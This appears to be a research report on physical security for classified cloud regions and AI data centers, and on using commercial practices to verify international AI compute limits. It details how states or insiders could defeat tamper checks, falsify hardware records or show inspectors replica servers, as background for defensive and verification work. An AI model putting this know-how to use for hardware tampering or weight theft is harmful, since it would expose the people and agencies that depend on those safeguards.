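Amazon signed a contract with the US intelligence agencies in 2013, reportedly worth $600 million, and opened its first Top Secret region the next year. AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017) describes that region as a copy of Amazon's public cloud in a secured, on-premises environment. The article doesn't establish who owns the building, though "on-premises" normally means on the customer's property. Amazon opened a Secret region in 2017 and has since added a second region at each level. AWS (2025) says that the newer Secret region's data centers were designed, built and accredited to meet intelligence directives, but doesn't name their owner.

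Microsoft has three Secret regions more than 500 miles apart. It opened its Top Secret regions in 2021 and did not disclose their locations, according to Data Center Dynamics.

With Google's service, by contrast, an organization installs a small version of Google Cloud in its own data center, where it can run without any connection to Google or the public internet (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The agency that hosts it has to protect the building.

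| Service | Building | Staff | AI chips announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret | Two regions; owner not established | Not established | Nvidia H100 |
| AWS Top Secret | Two regions; first described as on-premises, owner not established | Support from cleared US citizens | Not established |
| Azure Secret | Three regions; owner not established | Cleared US citizens | Nvidia H200 |
| Azure Top Secret | Undisclosed US locations; owner not established | Cleared US citizens | Nvidia H200 |
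| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Customer's own data center | Customer hosts and controls the service | Not established |

The claim about staff at Azure's Top Secret sites comes from Carahsoft's *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, a reseller's guide.

AWS (2024) put H100 GPUs in its Secret cloud in August 2024. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025) announced H200s for both of its classified clouds in December 2025, in a design that can grow to thousands of GPUs. AWS (2026) has offered Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs to government customers since May 2026, but in GovCloud, which handles unclassified data. H200s are therefore probably the newest chips that a provider has publicly confirmed in a classified region, although providers may have installed newer ones without announcing them.

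These appear to be ordinary commercial servers, because Microsoft uses the same product name, ND H200 v5, as in its public cloud. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which does not encrypt its memory or NVLink connections, so keeping intruders away from the hardware matters as much here as in a commercial data hall.

The contents of these regions are becoming more valuable to a thief who gets inside, because they might now include the weights of leading AI models as well as government secrets. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to put their AI on its classified networks, though some were still finalizing the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The following month NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud built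 with AWS for Secret data that includes nuclear weapons information.

### Cost and construction time

In November 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the US government, or about $38 million per megawatt. But the money also covers GovCloud, and much of the spending on any AI data center goes to chips, so the figure doesn't show how much classified security adds to the cost.

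Amazon has not said how much of the new capacity will be classified. If half of it were, and each AI chip used 2 kilowatts including its share of server and cooling power, the classified regions would gain about 325,000 chips. Construction was due to start in 2026.

The first Top Secret region took roughly a year from contract to opening. A customer can move much faster once an accredited building exists. In June 2026, Amazon opened its Secret cloud to defense contractors and said contractors could set up a classified environment in days, instead of the months they typically need to buy hardware and build a facility. Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it.

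Approval can hold up a project even when the chips are available. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI companies, announced plans to run its cloud inside accredited facilities. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) identifies clearance as the constraint. Leidos, a defense contractor, will handle accreditation and security design for CoreWeave.

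### How an agency accredits a building

Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, sets common rules for the rooms and buildings that hold sensitive compartmented information. This is the most closely guarded intelligence, which agencies restrict to people approved for a particular subject or source. A facility of this kind, called a SCIF, can be a single office or a whole data center.

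The directive is short, and the construction rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), usually called the Tech Spec.

A cloud company that wants to turn an empty hall in Virginia into a SCIF needs a government sponsor and cannot certify the hall on its own. An accrediting official from the responsible agency has to approve a construction security plan before work begins. The plan sets out who may enter the site, how the company will control deliveries, and who may see the drawings.

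Not all the builders need security clearances. In the United States, the rules generally call for American companies that employ citizens or permanent residents, though the accrediting official can allow other workers if the security plan includes extra precautions. The rules are stricter abroad, where a hostile government might recruit local workers. Cleared Americans may have to do the finishing work there, because someone closing up a wall could hide a microphone in it. Trained construction surveillance technicians also watch the workers and check materials for hidden devices. For a site in Virginia, the accrediting official decides whether this surveillance is necessary.

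The finished walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so that nobody can climb over them above a suspended ceiling. Bars or grilles must block any duct large enough for a person to crawl through. The walls must also muffle speech enough that people outside cannot understand it.

Door sensors and interior motion detectors raise an alarm if somebody enters while the SCIF is empty. The alarm equipment must detect tampering with itself, and guards must respond within minutes. These measures work well against burglars, but the rules do not require motion detectors in continuously occupied areas, and a large data center may have staff present around the clock. Even if they were installed there, motion detectors could not show whether a technician was opening the wrong server.

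The rules also cover emanations, the faint electrical and radio signals that equipment gives off while running. Someone with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from these signals. A government specialist reviews the equipment, the building and the distance to places an eavesdropper could reach, then recommends shielding, electrical filters or more separation where necessary, so not every SCIF has to be a shielded enclosure.

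Once the work is complete, the accrediting official reviews the documents, inspects the site and decides whether to approve it. Later changes also need approval. Under the Intelligence Community's *ICS 705-2*, an agency that has withdrawn a SCIF's accreditation can restore it one time under the original standards, but only if it has kept the site under Secret-level control and less than a year has passed. The agency must also review updated documents and inspect the site again.

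The intelligence agencies want to rely on each other's approvals. The Tech Spec was meant to let all 17 intelligence organizations do this, according to a presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). This is fairly safe among agencies of one government, because none of them benefits if another accredits a bugged building.

### Rules for the server

An accredited building does not make the computers inside it acceptable for classified work. A separate directive, ICD 503, covers the security of intelligence computer systems. The Defense Department has its own scheme for cloud services, which uses these impact levels:

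- Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information.
- Level 4 covers unclassified information that the government has to control, such as some technical or personal data.
- Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, including data in unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

The department no longer uses levels 1 and 3. The Pentagon's AI agreements also mention Level 7, which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

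The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews a provider's service and can issue a provisional authorization. Each defense organization then decides whether to use the service for its own data. Palmer (2025) announced in May 2025 that Google's disconnected cloud, already approved for Top Secret work, had received Level 6 authorization. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services the authorization covers, such as backup and storage.

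There is little public information about whether anyone examines the server boards. AWS says its Top Secret cloud complies with Revision 4 of NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. One of these controls is inspecting hardware for tampering, at random, on a schedule or when there is reason for suspicion. But organizations select controls to suit their systems, and AWS does not say whether it uses this one. Another intelligence directive, ICD 731, requires agencies to assess threats to the supply chains of their most important products. An agency could meet that requirement by researching a supplier, without opening any of the supplier's servers.

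Published rules are more concrete about buildings than about the hardware inside them. For a SCIF abroad, builders may have to buy materials from suppliers chosen at random, X-ray them and keep them in a guarded store until they go into the walls. No published rule requires the same treatment for every motherboard in a classified cloud region. AWS's pages on its Secret and Top Secret clouds cover accreditation, and the Top Secret page also covers isolation and cleared staff, but neither mentions board images or chassis switches. The agencies may well inspect the hardware and keep their methods secret, because publishing them would help an attacker.

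Without a board inspection, a server that arrived with a passive interposer inside could enter an accredited hall unnoticed. The attacker would still have trouble using the device. Azure's Top Secret regions are air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet, and AWS promises complete physical and network isolation for its Top Secret cloud. An interposer could copy data but could not easily send it out, so an accomplice might have to collect it. A stolen attestation key would also be less useful, because users connect to a classified region through dedicated government links that the thief's computer cannot reach.

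Some users can still reach an air-gapped region over a network. According to Microsoft, Azure Government Secret connects directly to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information, which has users at bases around the world. Any of them could misuse legitimate access.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The investigation, which covered less sensitive government systems, found a serious gap between staffing rules and practice.

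The rules on who could handle the data seemed to forbid this. According to ProPublica, cloud companies selling to the government have had to show since 2011 how they would ensure that people working with federal data had the right authorization and background checks. Microsoft's solution was to have the foreign engineer send commands to a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, who entered them into the system.

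Many escorts could not judge whether the commands were safe. Windows Central, summarizing the investigation, notes that many earned "barely more than minimum wage" and were less qualified than the engineers they supervised. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." An engineer could have hidden a harmful instruction in a routine repair, and the escort would have entered it with valid credentials.

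These systems held data at impact levels 4 and 5, which is sensitive but unclassified. ProPublica did not show that China-based engineers had worked on the Secret or Top Secret regions, and it described a risk rather than a known theft. It later found that Microsoft had also used China-based staff to support other parts of the government.

Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud, according to a ProPublica podcast quoted in Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts and that foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in 2025, and the plan did not mention foreign engineers or operations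 in China. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, had not known about the escorts and said, "I probably should have known about this."

In August, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. The next month, the Pentagon banned cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems. Other foreign engineers can still do maintenance, but companies must keep a record of it, according to ProPublica.

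The department could demand documents, refuse authorization or cancel a contract, but it still missed the arrangement for years, apparently because it relied on the company's description of its own staff. An outside verifier with fewer powers could make the same mistake by relying on a provider's hardware records.

Air-gapped regions would make this kind of remote maintenance much harder, but the weakness in the escort system could also arise inside a SCIF. If an uncleared specialist has to repair a cooling system or a server, someone with a clearance normally accompanies them. The escort can stop the specialist from wandering off, but may not recognize that they are installing the wrong part.

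### Leaks from accredited facilities

People with clearances have repeatedly carried secrets out of facilities that met the government's physical rules. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who worked in a SCIF at a base in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet onto rewritable discs, carried the discs out of the building and gave the documents to WikiLeaks. The SCIF's walls didn't prevent this because Manning was allowed through the door.

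Edward Snowden, a contractor who left the National Security Agency's Hawaii site in 2013 with a huge collection of files, is a closer parallel to a cloud administrator because he had worked as a systems administrator. That job can give one person access to far more data than an ordinary user needs, and technical reasons to move files.

Colleagues of Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had noticed warning signs before his arrest in April 2023. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit and posted classified material on Discord, a chat service, over many months. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors knew he had been looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and had seen him taking notes on it. Some did not fully report what they knew, and the leaks continued. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

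These cases involve stolen information, not altered hardware, so they don't show how often someone could fit an interposer in a classified data center. Installing one would be harder than copying a file, because the insider would have to bring the device in, open a server and avoid notice while the server was off. But Manning got discs out of a SCIF, and DDRop's interposer is also compact, so searches at the door would have to catch items coming in as well as going out. The Teixeira case also suggests that a chassis alarm would be of little use if supervisors accepted any plausible excuse for it.

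### What could be stricter

"The strictest known commercial security" is probably an accurate description of the buildings and staff. Few other customers could require a cloud provider to staff its regions with cleared citizens, build them to a government specification and disconnect them from the internet. The regions also show that companies can run GPUs under these conditions, at least at the scale of thousands that Microsoft describes.

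Tamper evidence for servers could be stronger than what classified regions are publicly known to provide. Apple publishes more about how it checks individual machines for Private Cloud Compute, including images taken at the factory, sealed cases and tamper switches. A provider could combine these checks with a SCIF's walls, guards and cleared staff. Some may already do so in secret, but there is no public evidence of it. Accreditation alone also doesn't establish that a region would reach the highest of RAND's five security levels, which are based on how capable an attacker the site could withstand.

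The claim fails completely if the host government is itself under suspicion, because every safeguard in these regions serves that government. Its official accredits the building, its agencies decide who gets a clearance, and its rules keep inspection results from outsiders. The building is meant to exclude visitors such as a foreign inspector who wants to look inside a server, and the air gap that stops a spy from sending data out would also stop the servers from sending attestation reports to a foreign verifier.

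The 2021 Tech Spec does provide for some foreigners, with a chapter on spaces inside American SCIFs for "second party" staff from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' closest intelligence partners. These allies share intelligence and a common interest in protecting it. A rival government also could not rely on the cloud company's staff to report a violation, because the host government grants their clearances and could imprison them for revealing what they had seen.

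## Where commercial protection fails against a foreign state

When the attacker is a foreign state, the provider, its guards and its host government all want to find the tampering. Commercial controls can still fail, because their designers mostly planned for thieves, rogue employees and careless suppliers rather than for a state that can spend years preparing to attack one target.

### How capable the attacker is

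*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop most attacks from the matching class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
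| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The most capable states can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but there are only a handful of top-priority ones. RAND classes these as OC5, its highest level of "operational capacity". Attackers at this level have skills years ahead of published research, as well as spies, legal cover and access to communications networks. Most commercial servers will never justify such an effort, but a server holding the weights of a leading AI model might.

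### Intercepting shipments

The best evidence of states tampering with hardware in transit comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency intercepts servers, routers and other equipment on the way to its targets and takes them to a secret location. Staff there open the packages, install "beacon implants", repack the equipment and send it on to the original address.

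One shipment was bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. Several months later, a beacon contacted the NSA's hidden servers. The agency discovered that the equipment also carried mobile-phone traffic and began collecting records of who called whom and where they were.

This case counts as proven because the NSA was describing its own operation to its own staff, in an article that became public in May 2014. A leaked catalogue of surveillance tools, NSA (2013), also lists a hardware implant for a commercial HP server, which the agency would install by intercepting the machine. The entry is good evidence that the tool existed, but not that anyone used it against a particular customer.

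Other details rest on journalists' accounts. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote that the NSA repackages devices with a factory seal, but the newsletter's account does not mention a seal. WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* notes that the NSA would not answer Der Spiegel's specific questions about its hacking operations.

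A cloud provider has to catch this kind of tampering when the server arrives, using the factory's photographs to find an added part and the root of trust to find altered firmware. The newsletter doesn't specify which kind of implant the Syrian equipment contained.

Both checks work only if the attacker cannot alter the factory's records on their way to the provider. A tamper switch fails if someone has found a way to open the case without releasing the switch, and an intelligence agency can buy the same model and practice for months.

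The Syrian case shows that a state can open a shipment and deliver it without alarming the customer. Nothing suggests that the Syrian company used photographs, a tamper switch and a signed component list together, so the case doesn't show that a state can get past all three. The beacon also needed a network connection to report back, which a careful provider might have blocked or noticed.

### Corrupting a supplier

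Checks on arrival compare a part with a reference. If a state corrupts the factory, a component supplier or the designer before that reference exists, the altered part will match it and pass.

In one proven case outside cloud computing, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades, as RAND recounts. Comparing one machine with another from the same factory could not have exposed a weakness that the owners had built into the design.

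Public evidence that suppliers have tampered with server hardware is much weaker. Nobody has publicly proved the Supermicro allegations, and RAND likewise describes China's efforts to use Huawei and ZTE against American systems as alleged. The Intercept quoted warnings in classified American documents from 2009 and 2011 that foreign states could subvert supply chains at every stage from design to disposal, but these warnings do not establish that any state did so.

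To catch a corrupt supplier, a provider needs a reference from an independent source, and has to assume that the state has not corrupted that source too. Such a reference helps less with chips than with boards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms. The draft asks organizations to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that the host computer cannot read protected memory. These tests should find missing or broken protections, but they could easily miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

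A state could also steal a supplier's signing keys instead of tampering with its products. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued security certificates for websites. They produced false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users, according to RAND. Someone who stole the key that signs a server maker's platform certificates could similarly give an altered server a component list that passed every check.

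### Recruiting staff and contractors

It may be easier to recruit someone who already has permission to open the server. The experts RAND consulted gave a standard state operation a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding through bribery or persuasion, and a top-priority operation more than 80%. These estimates assume an average technology company with basic security, so they don't give the odds at a well-guarded data center. The experts also disagreed widely about human spying.

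A recruited employee may not know who is behind the request. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as almost anyone and choose a story to suit the employee's beliefs. Someone who would never help a foreign government might help a person posing as an activist, or accept money to try out what they are told is a new product.

States have recruited people who had passed much stricter vetting than a cloud company can do. Ana Montes, who opposed American policy in Central America, spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen of the FBI said he spied purely for money. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) reported that the NSA employs its own human agents to support its electronic spying. However, Montes, Hanssen and the insiders who leaked secrets from classified facilities all passed on information, and none of these cases involved altering a server.

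If a technician recruited by a foreign state has a genuine repair order, the badge record and chassis alarm will match it. The provider then depends on a second person to photograph the board before the technician closes the case. This check works only if the second person is honest and someone can recognize a part that doesn't belong.

Background checks can expose a recruit only if the recruit has left a trace in the records the company can search. The SL5 draft uses a questionnaire modeled on the US government's clearance form, but a private company can consult only the sources the law allows. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be enough against a top-priority state operation.

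Colleagues may notice something that a background check misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. A provider therefore has good reason to encourage reports, but it can't count on getting one.

### Long covert access to a site

Attackers may also reach the servers repeatedly under false identities, for example as cleaners or maintenance workers. Rack alarms, chassis switches, cameras and regular inspections have to catch them. These controls depend on guards recognizing an impostor and on inspectors coming often enough to find any device the attackers plant while it is still there.

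Criminals have done this on a smaller scale. According to RAND, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

The best-known state example is less certain. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that a mechanic carried Stuxnet, software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, into the Natanz site on a USB device. The operation reportedly set up several front companies to get the mechanic inside. RAND describes the mechanic's role as alleged.

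More frequent inspections limit how long an implant can operate. RAND suggests monthly sweeps for unauthorized devices at SL3 and thorough inspections, perhaps weekly, at SL5. If attackers install a device on a random day and the next inspection always finds it, it will operate for about 15 days on average with monthly sweeps and three or four with weekly ones. Inspections on either schedule would miss a quick key theft, which only the alarms, cameras and access records can reveal.

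An attacker can pick up a server's faint emanations without touching it, so tamper evidence would not help. Current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against these emanations outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. RAND reports that many experts think such signals carry too little data to reveal a whole model's weights, but they could reveal the key that decrypts the weights.

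### What the highest security levels require

At SL4, RAND recommends that no one or two people be able to reach the protected servers without further approval. It also recommends logging every visit, banning phones, laptops and storage devices from the area, and using confidential computing that resists physical attack. GPU versions lacked this resistance when RAND wrote its report.

SL5 adds armed guards and a rule that nobody interacts with the system alone. Inspectors look for drill holes, replaced cables and unauthorized devices. A model's weights stay on a completely isolated network except where the model is serving users. For models in use, RAND proposes specialized hardware, housed in a tamperproof enclosure, that can run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no existing version of this hardware.

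The supply-chain rules are equally strict. The organization has to develop its own hardware or choose products recommended by a very reliable source, such as a national security agency. It also needs mathematical proof that the most security-critical components work as designed.

RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

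The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the SL5 draft to help AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft requires two authorized people to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times. It also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, using techniques such as X-rays, before first use and periodically afterward.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 report. It concludes that companies could already build SL5 data centers with proven technology if those centers only run finished models. The centers would have fixed software and tightly limited network connections and physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

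*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private companies can provide. A company can buy secure equipment, but it cannot search intelligence files when it hires a technician. Each extra layer of security also costs much more, while much of the benefit goes to society.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. Work on one is now under way. In July 2026, NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as a draft. It analyzes threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST's agenda (2026) for a July workshop lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

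The table compares some of RAND's SL5 measures with the closest commercial practices that companies have made public.

| SL5 measure | Closest public commercial practice |
|---|---|
| Nobody interacts with the system alone | Three Apple teams attend each certificate ceremony; a similar rule for repairs is not established |
| Frequent inspection of every device | Apple checks each PCC node before certifying it but publishes no schedule for repeating the hardware checks |
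| Specialized hardware in a tamperproof enclosure | Apple's sealed servers with tamper switches; alarmed enclosures on some Google racks |
| Hardware developed internally or recommended by a very reliable source | Apple and Google design some of their own chips but also use other companies' processors |
| Completely isolated network | Air-gapped classified regions; PCC has to serve phones over the internet |
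| Eight independent layers of security | Not established for any provider |

No public evidence shows that a commercial cloud provider meets SL5. *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights*, an undated forum post, informally estimated that most AI labs were at SL2 or SL3, but it does not measure any provider's physical security.

### When attacking many servers becomes too costly

Apple argues that physical attacks on PCC would be expensive to repeat on many nodes and likely to be discovered. If its checks had only a 10% chance of catching any one altered node, an attacker who altered a single node would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. The chance that every altered node goes unnoticed falls to about 35% (0.9^10) with 10 nodes and about 1 in 38,000 with 100.

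Those 100 would still receive only about 1% of requests in a fleet of 10,000. To read most users' messages, or to have a good chance of reading one particular message, a state would need to alter thousands. Even fairly weak inspection is therefore a strong defense, provided target diffusion works.

Sending users' requests to random servers doesn't protect a model's weights from a spy. Every server that runs the model needs the weights, or a share of them if the model is spread across several servers. Each of these servers or small groups holds the same weights, so the spy needs to compromise only one and can choose whichever is easiest to reach.

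The size of the weights provides some protection. IAPS notes that a model can take up terabytes, which makes it harder to remove unnoticed. RAND's SL5 rules allow no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, so a 2-terabyte model would take at least 40 months to copy out this way. But an accomplice could carry a storage device out of the building, so the provider must also search people as they leave. Size doesn't protect valuable research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of these can leak in a brief conversation.

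The calculation for PCC also assumes that each altered node gives Apple a separate chance to discover the attack. But a corrupt supplier could make the same change to every board at little extra cost. If the reference also contained that change, inspectors would miss it however many boards they checked. Distributing the altered boards widely would still give outside researchers more chances to find it.

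States may also find attacks cheaper than an outsider would estimate. RAND explains that they build up tools and skills over many years and reuse them, so one more operation can cost much less than developing the method did. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. This does not disprove Apple's claim, because some victims may have discovered the attacks privately, but it makes the absence of public cases weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Apple's auditor, EY, also lists attackers with advanced technical resources among the risks that could defeat Apple's controls.

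A provider can recover some of the advantage of scale by choosing at random, after delivery, which servers will hold valuable weights. If it chooses 100 servers out of 10,000, a state that intercepts and alters one shipped server has a 1% chance of having altered one that will hold the weights. The choice has to stay secret until delivery. Random selection also doesn't protect against a technician recruited later, who may know which racks hold the weights.

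### When layers fail together

Defenders of commercial security can reply that a state has to defeat several layers of protection to compromise even one valuable server. RAND recommends two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should hold even if the attacker has defeated all the others.

An attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each of eight independent layers would have a 1 in 256 chance, or about 0.4%, of getting past them all. If there were also a 5% chance that the attacker controlled something all eight layers depend on, the overall chance would rise to about 5.4%, almost all of it from the shared weakness.

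Layered protections are most useful against interception. Someone who opens a crate may have to repair its seal, defeat the tamper switch, hide a new part from the camera and keep the firmware measurements unchanged. These tasks require different skills, and a mistake in any of them could expose the attack.

A corrupt factory can defeat several of the same controls, because it applies the seal, activates the switch, takes the photographs and writes the component list. Similarly, a technician with a genuine repair order has an innocent explanation for opening both the rack and the server.

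Using different suppliers can remove some of these shared weaknesses. For connections between data centers, the SL5 draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different companies, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data. Apple's requirement for two roots of trust from independent vendors follows the same principle, but it helps less if an attacker can reach both chips in one visit.

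A provider can look for other shared weaknesses by working out, for each supplier, employee and database, which protections would fail if a state controlled it. If the component list, the hardware ledger and the labels on the reference photographs all come from one factory database, one false entry could corrupt all three.

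## Using commercial practices to check governed AI compute

A provider that intends to break the limits it has accepted on its AI chips will want to hide any tampering, and its government may too. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the prover is a government acting together with all its domestic companies. In that case, the verifier can't rely on anyone who staffs, supplies or guards the data center.

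### What the verifier needs to know

Suppose a country agrees to limit its AI training runs and declares a data center with 10,000 servers, or nodes, each holding eight AI chips. The verifier needs to know which chips exist, where they are, whether anyone has altered them or the devices that monitor them, and whether it would notice an alteration made between visits.

Declared chips are fairly easy to count, but there may also be undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but located the buildings for only 15% of them. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Tamper evidence does not help find hidden data centers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*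 (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

Chips can also move after the count. A server at a known location can check for this by timing a chip's signed reply to a request. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the signer is nearby. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracts the chip's private key can fake its location, so this check also depends on nobody having tampered with the chip.

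The table rates the commercial practices against these needs. The ratings are inferences from how the practices work, not published assessments.

| Commercial practice | What it could help establish | Value to the verifier | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity keys fused into chips | Which chips exist | Usable as it is | The chip maker is outside the prover's control, and nobody has extracted the keys |
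| Signed component lists | Which chips and parts exist | Usable if the verifier takes part | The verifier gets the lists from the manufacturer and scans the machines itself |
| Registries of processors | Where chips are | Usable if the verifier takes part | Inspectors visit and match the chip IDs |
| Board photographs and X-rays | Whether anyone has altered a node | Usable if the verifier takes part | The verifier takes the images and helps make the reference |
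| Certification of each node | Whether anyone has altered a node | Usable if the verifier takes part | A certificate needs the verifier's signature |
| Seals, cameras and guards | Whether anyone reached a node between visits | Usable if the verifier takes part | The verifier supplies and checks its own |
| Chassis switches and their logs | Whether anyone opened a node between visits | Unusable | The prover runs the controller that reports the alarm |
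| Audits that the operator commissions | Whether the controls work | Unusable | The prover chooses the auditor and supplies the records |
| Accreditation of classified regions | Whether the building is secure | Unusable | The host government accredits the building and keeps foreign inspectors out |

### Evidence that the operator controls

In commercial practice, the operator keeps the reference images, signing keys and alarm logs, and decides who enters the site. An operator that had altered 100 nodes could keep its records consistent by filing photographs of the altered boards as references, certifying the nodes with its own key and deleting the alarms. It could also show visitors a different hall.

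A cloud customer has some reason to be reassured when independent records agree, because falsifying them all would require several employees to deceive their employer. With governed AI compute, the employer itself may have ordered the falsification. A cheating operator can produce the same clean records as an honest one, so the records should not change the verifier's estimate of the chance of cheating. If that estimate was 20% before the verifier read them, it should still be 20% afterward.

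A recent criminal case suggests that a dishonest owner might show inspectors fake servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The men allegedly staged non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are true, inspectors who only read serial numbers could have approved the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs, examine the labels for tampering and check the identity of anyone who meets them. A stronger test is to have a sample of working chips answer a cryptographic challenge.

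Even a valid signature from a working chip is weak evidence if the chip's owner has had months to attack it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail and argues that a party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access to the machine that produces the evidence. A verifier can hardly keep a prover out of its own data center, but it can insist on sharing control of the evidence.

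### Sharing references, keys, seals and logs

The prover and verifier could make the reference together. They would pick a few boards at random from a shipment, photograph and X-ray them, take them apart in the same room, and each keep a signed copy of the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar method for firmware, in which the two sides would emulate a compliant startup inside a protected environment and jointly record the correct measurements. The prover could then keep its code private without the verifier having to accept the hardware designer's figures.

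The verifier's monitoring devices need the same treatment, because the prover will suspect them of spying. The paper recommends simple, open designs that are the same for all parties. The prover would scan the devices and take apart a random sample before installing the rest. A joint golden reference, like any other, does not expose flaws in the design itself, so a verifier that distrusts the designer has to search the design for backdoors.

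Signing authority is easier to divide. Three teams attend Apple's certificate ceremony, but all three work for Apple. If each certificate needed signatures from both the prover and the verifier, neither could approve a node alone. The verifier would sign only after its inspectors had examined the node, but it could also shut down the prover's servers by refusing to sign. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a milder option for chips that need a regular license to keep running. Designated chips belonging to the prover would issue the licenses, and the verifier would watch all communication with them, so it would know about every license but could not block one. Proposals to require several governments' cryptographic approval before a training run are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype or settled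 what happens when one party does not respond.

To cover the time between visits, inspectors could put their own seals on the servers, photograph each seal's unique pattern, and check it against the photograph on the next visit. But repairs would break seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, the 80,000 chips in the example would need about 360 replacements a year, so the verifier would have to attend or film about one repair a day. A resident team could do this, but a team that visited twice a year would find hundreds of broken seals a year, with only the prover's explanation for them.

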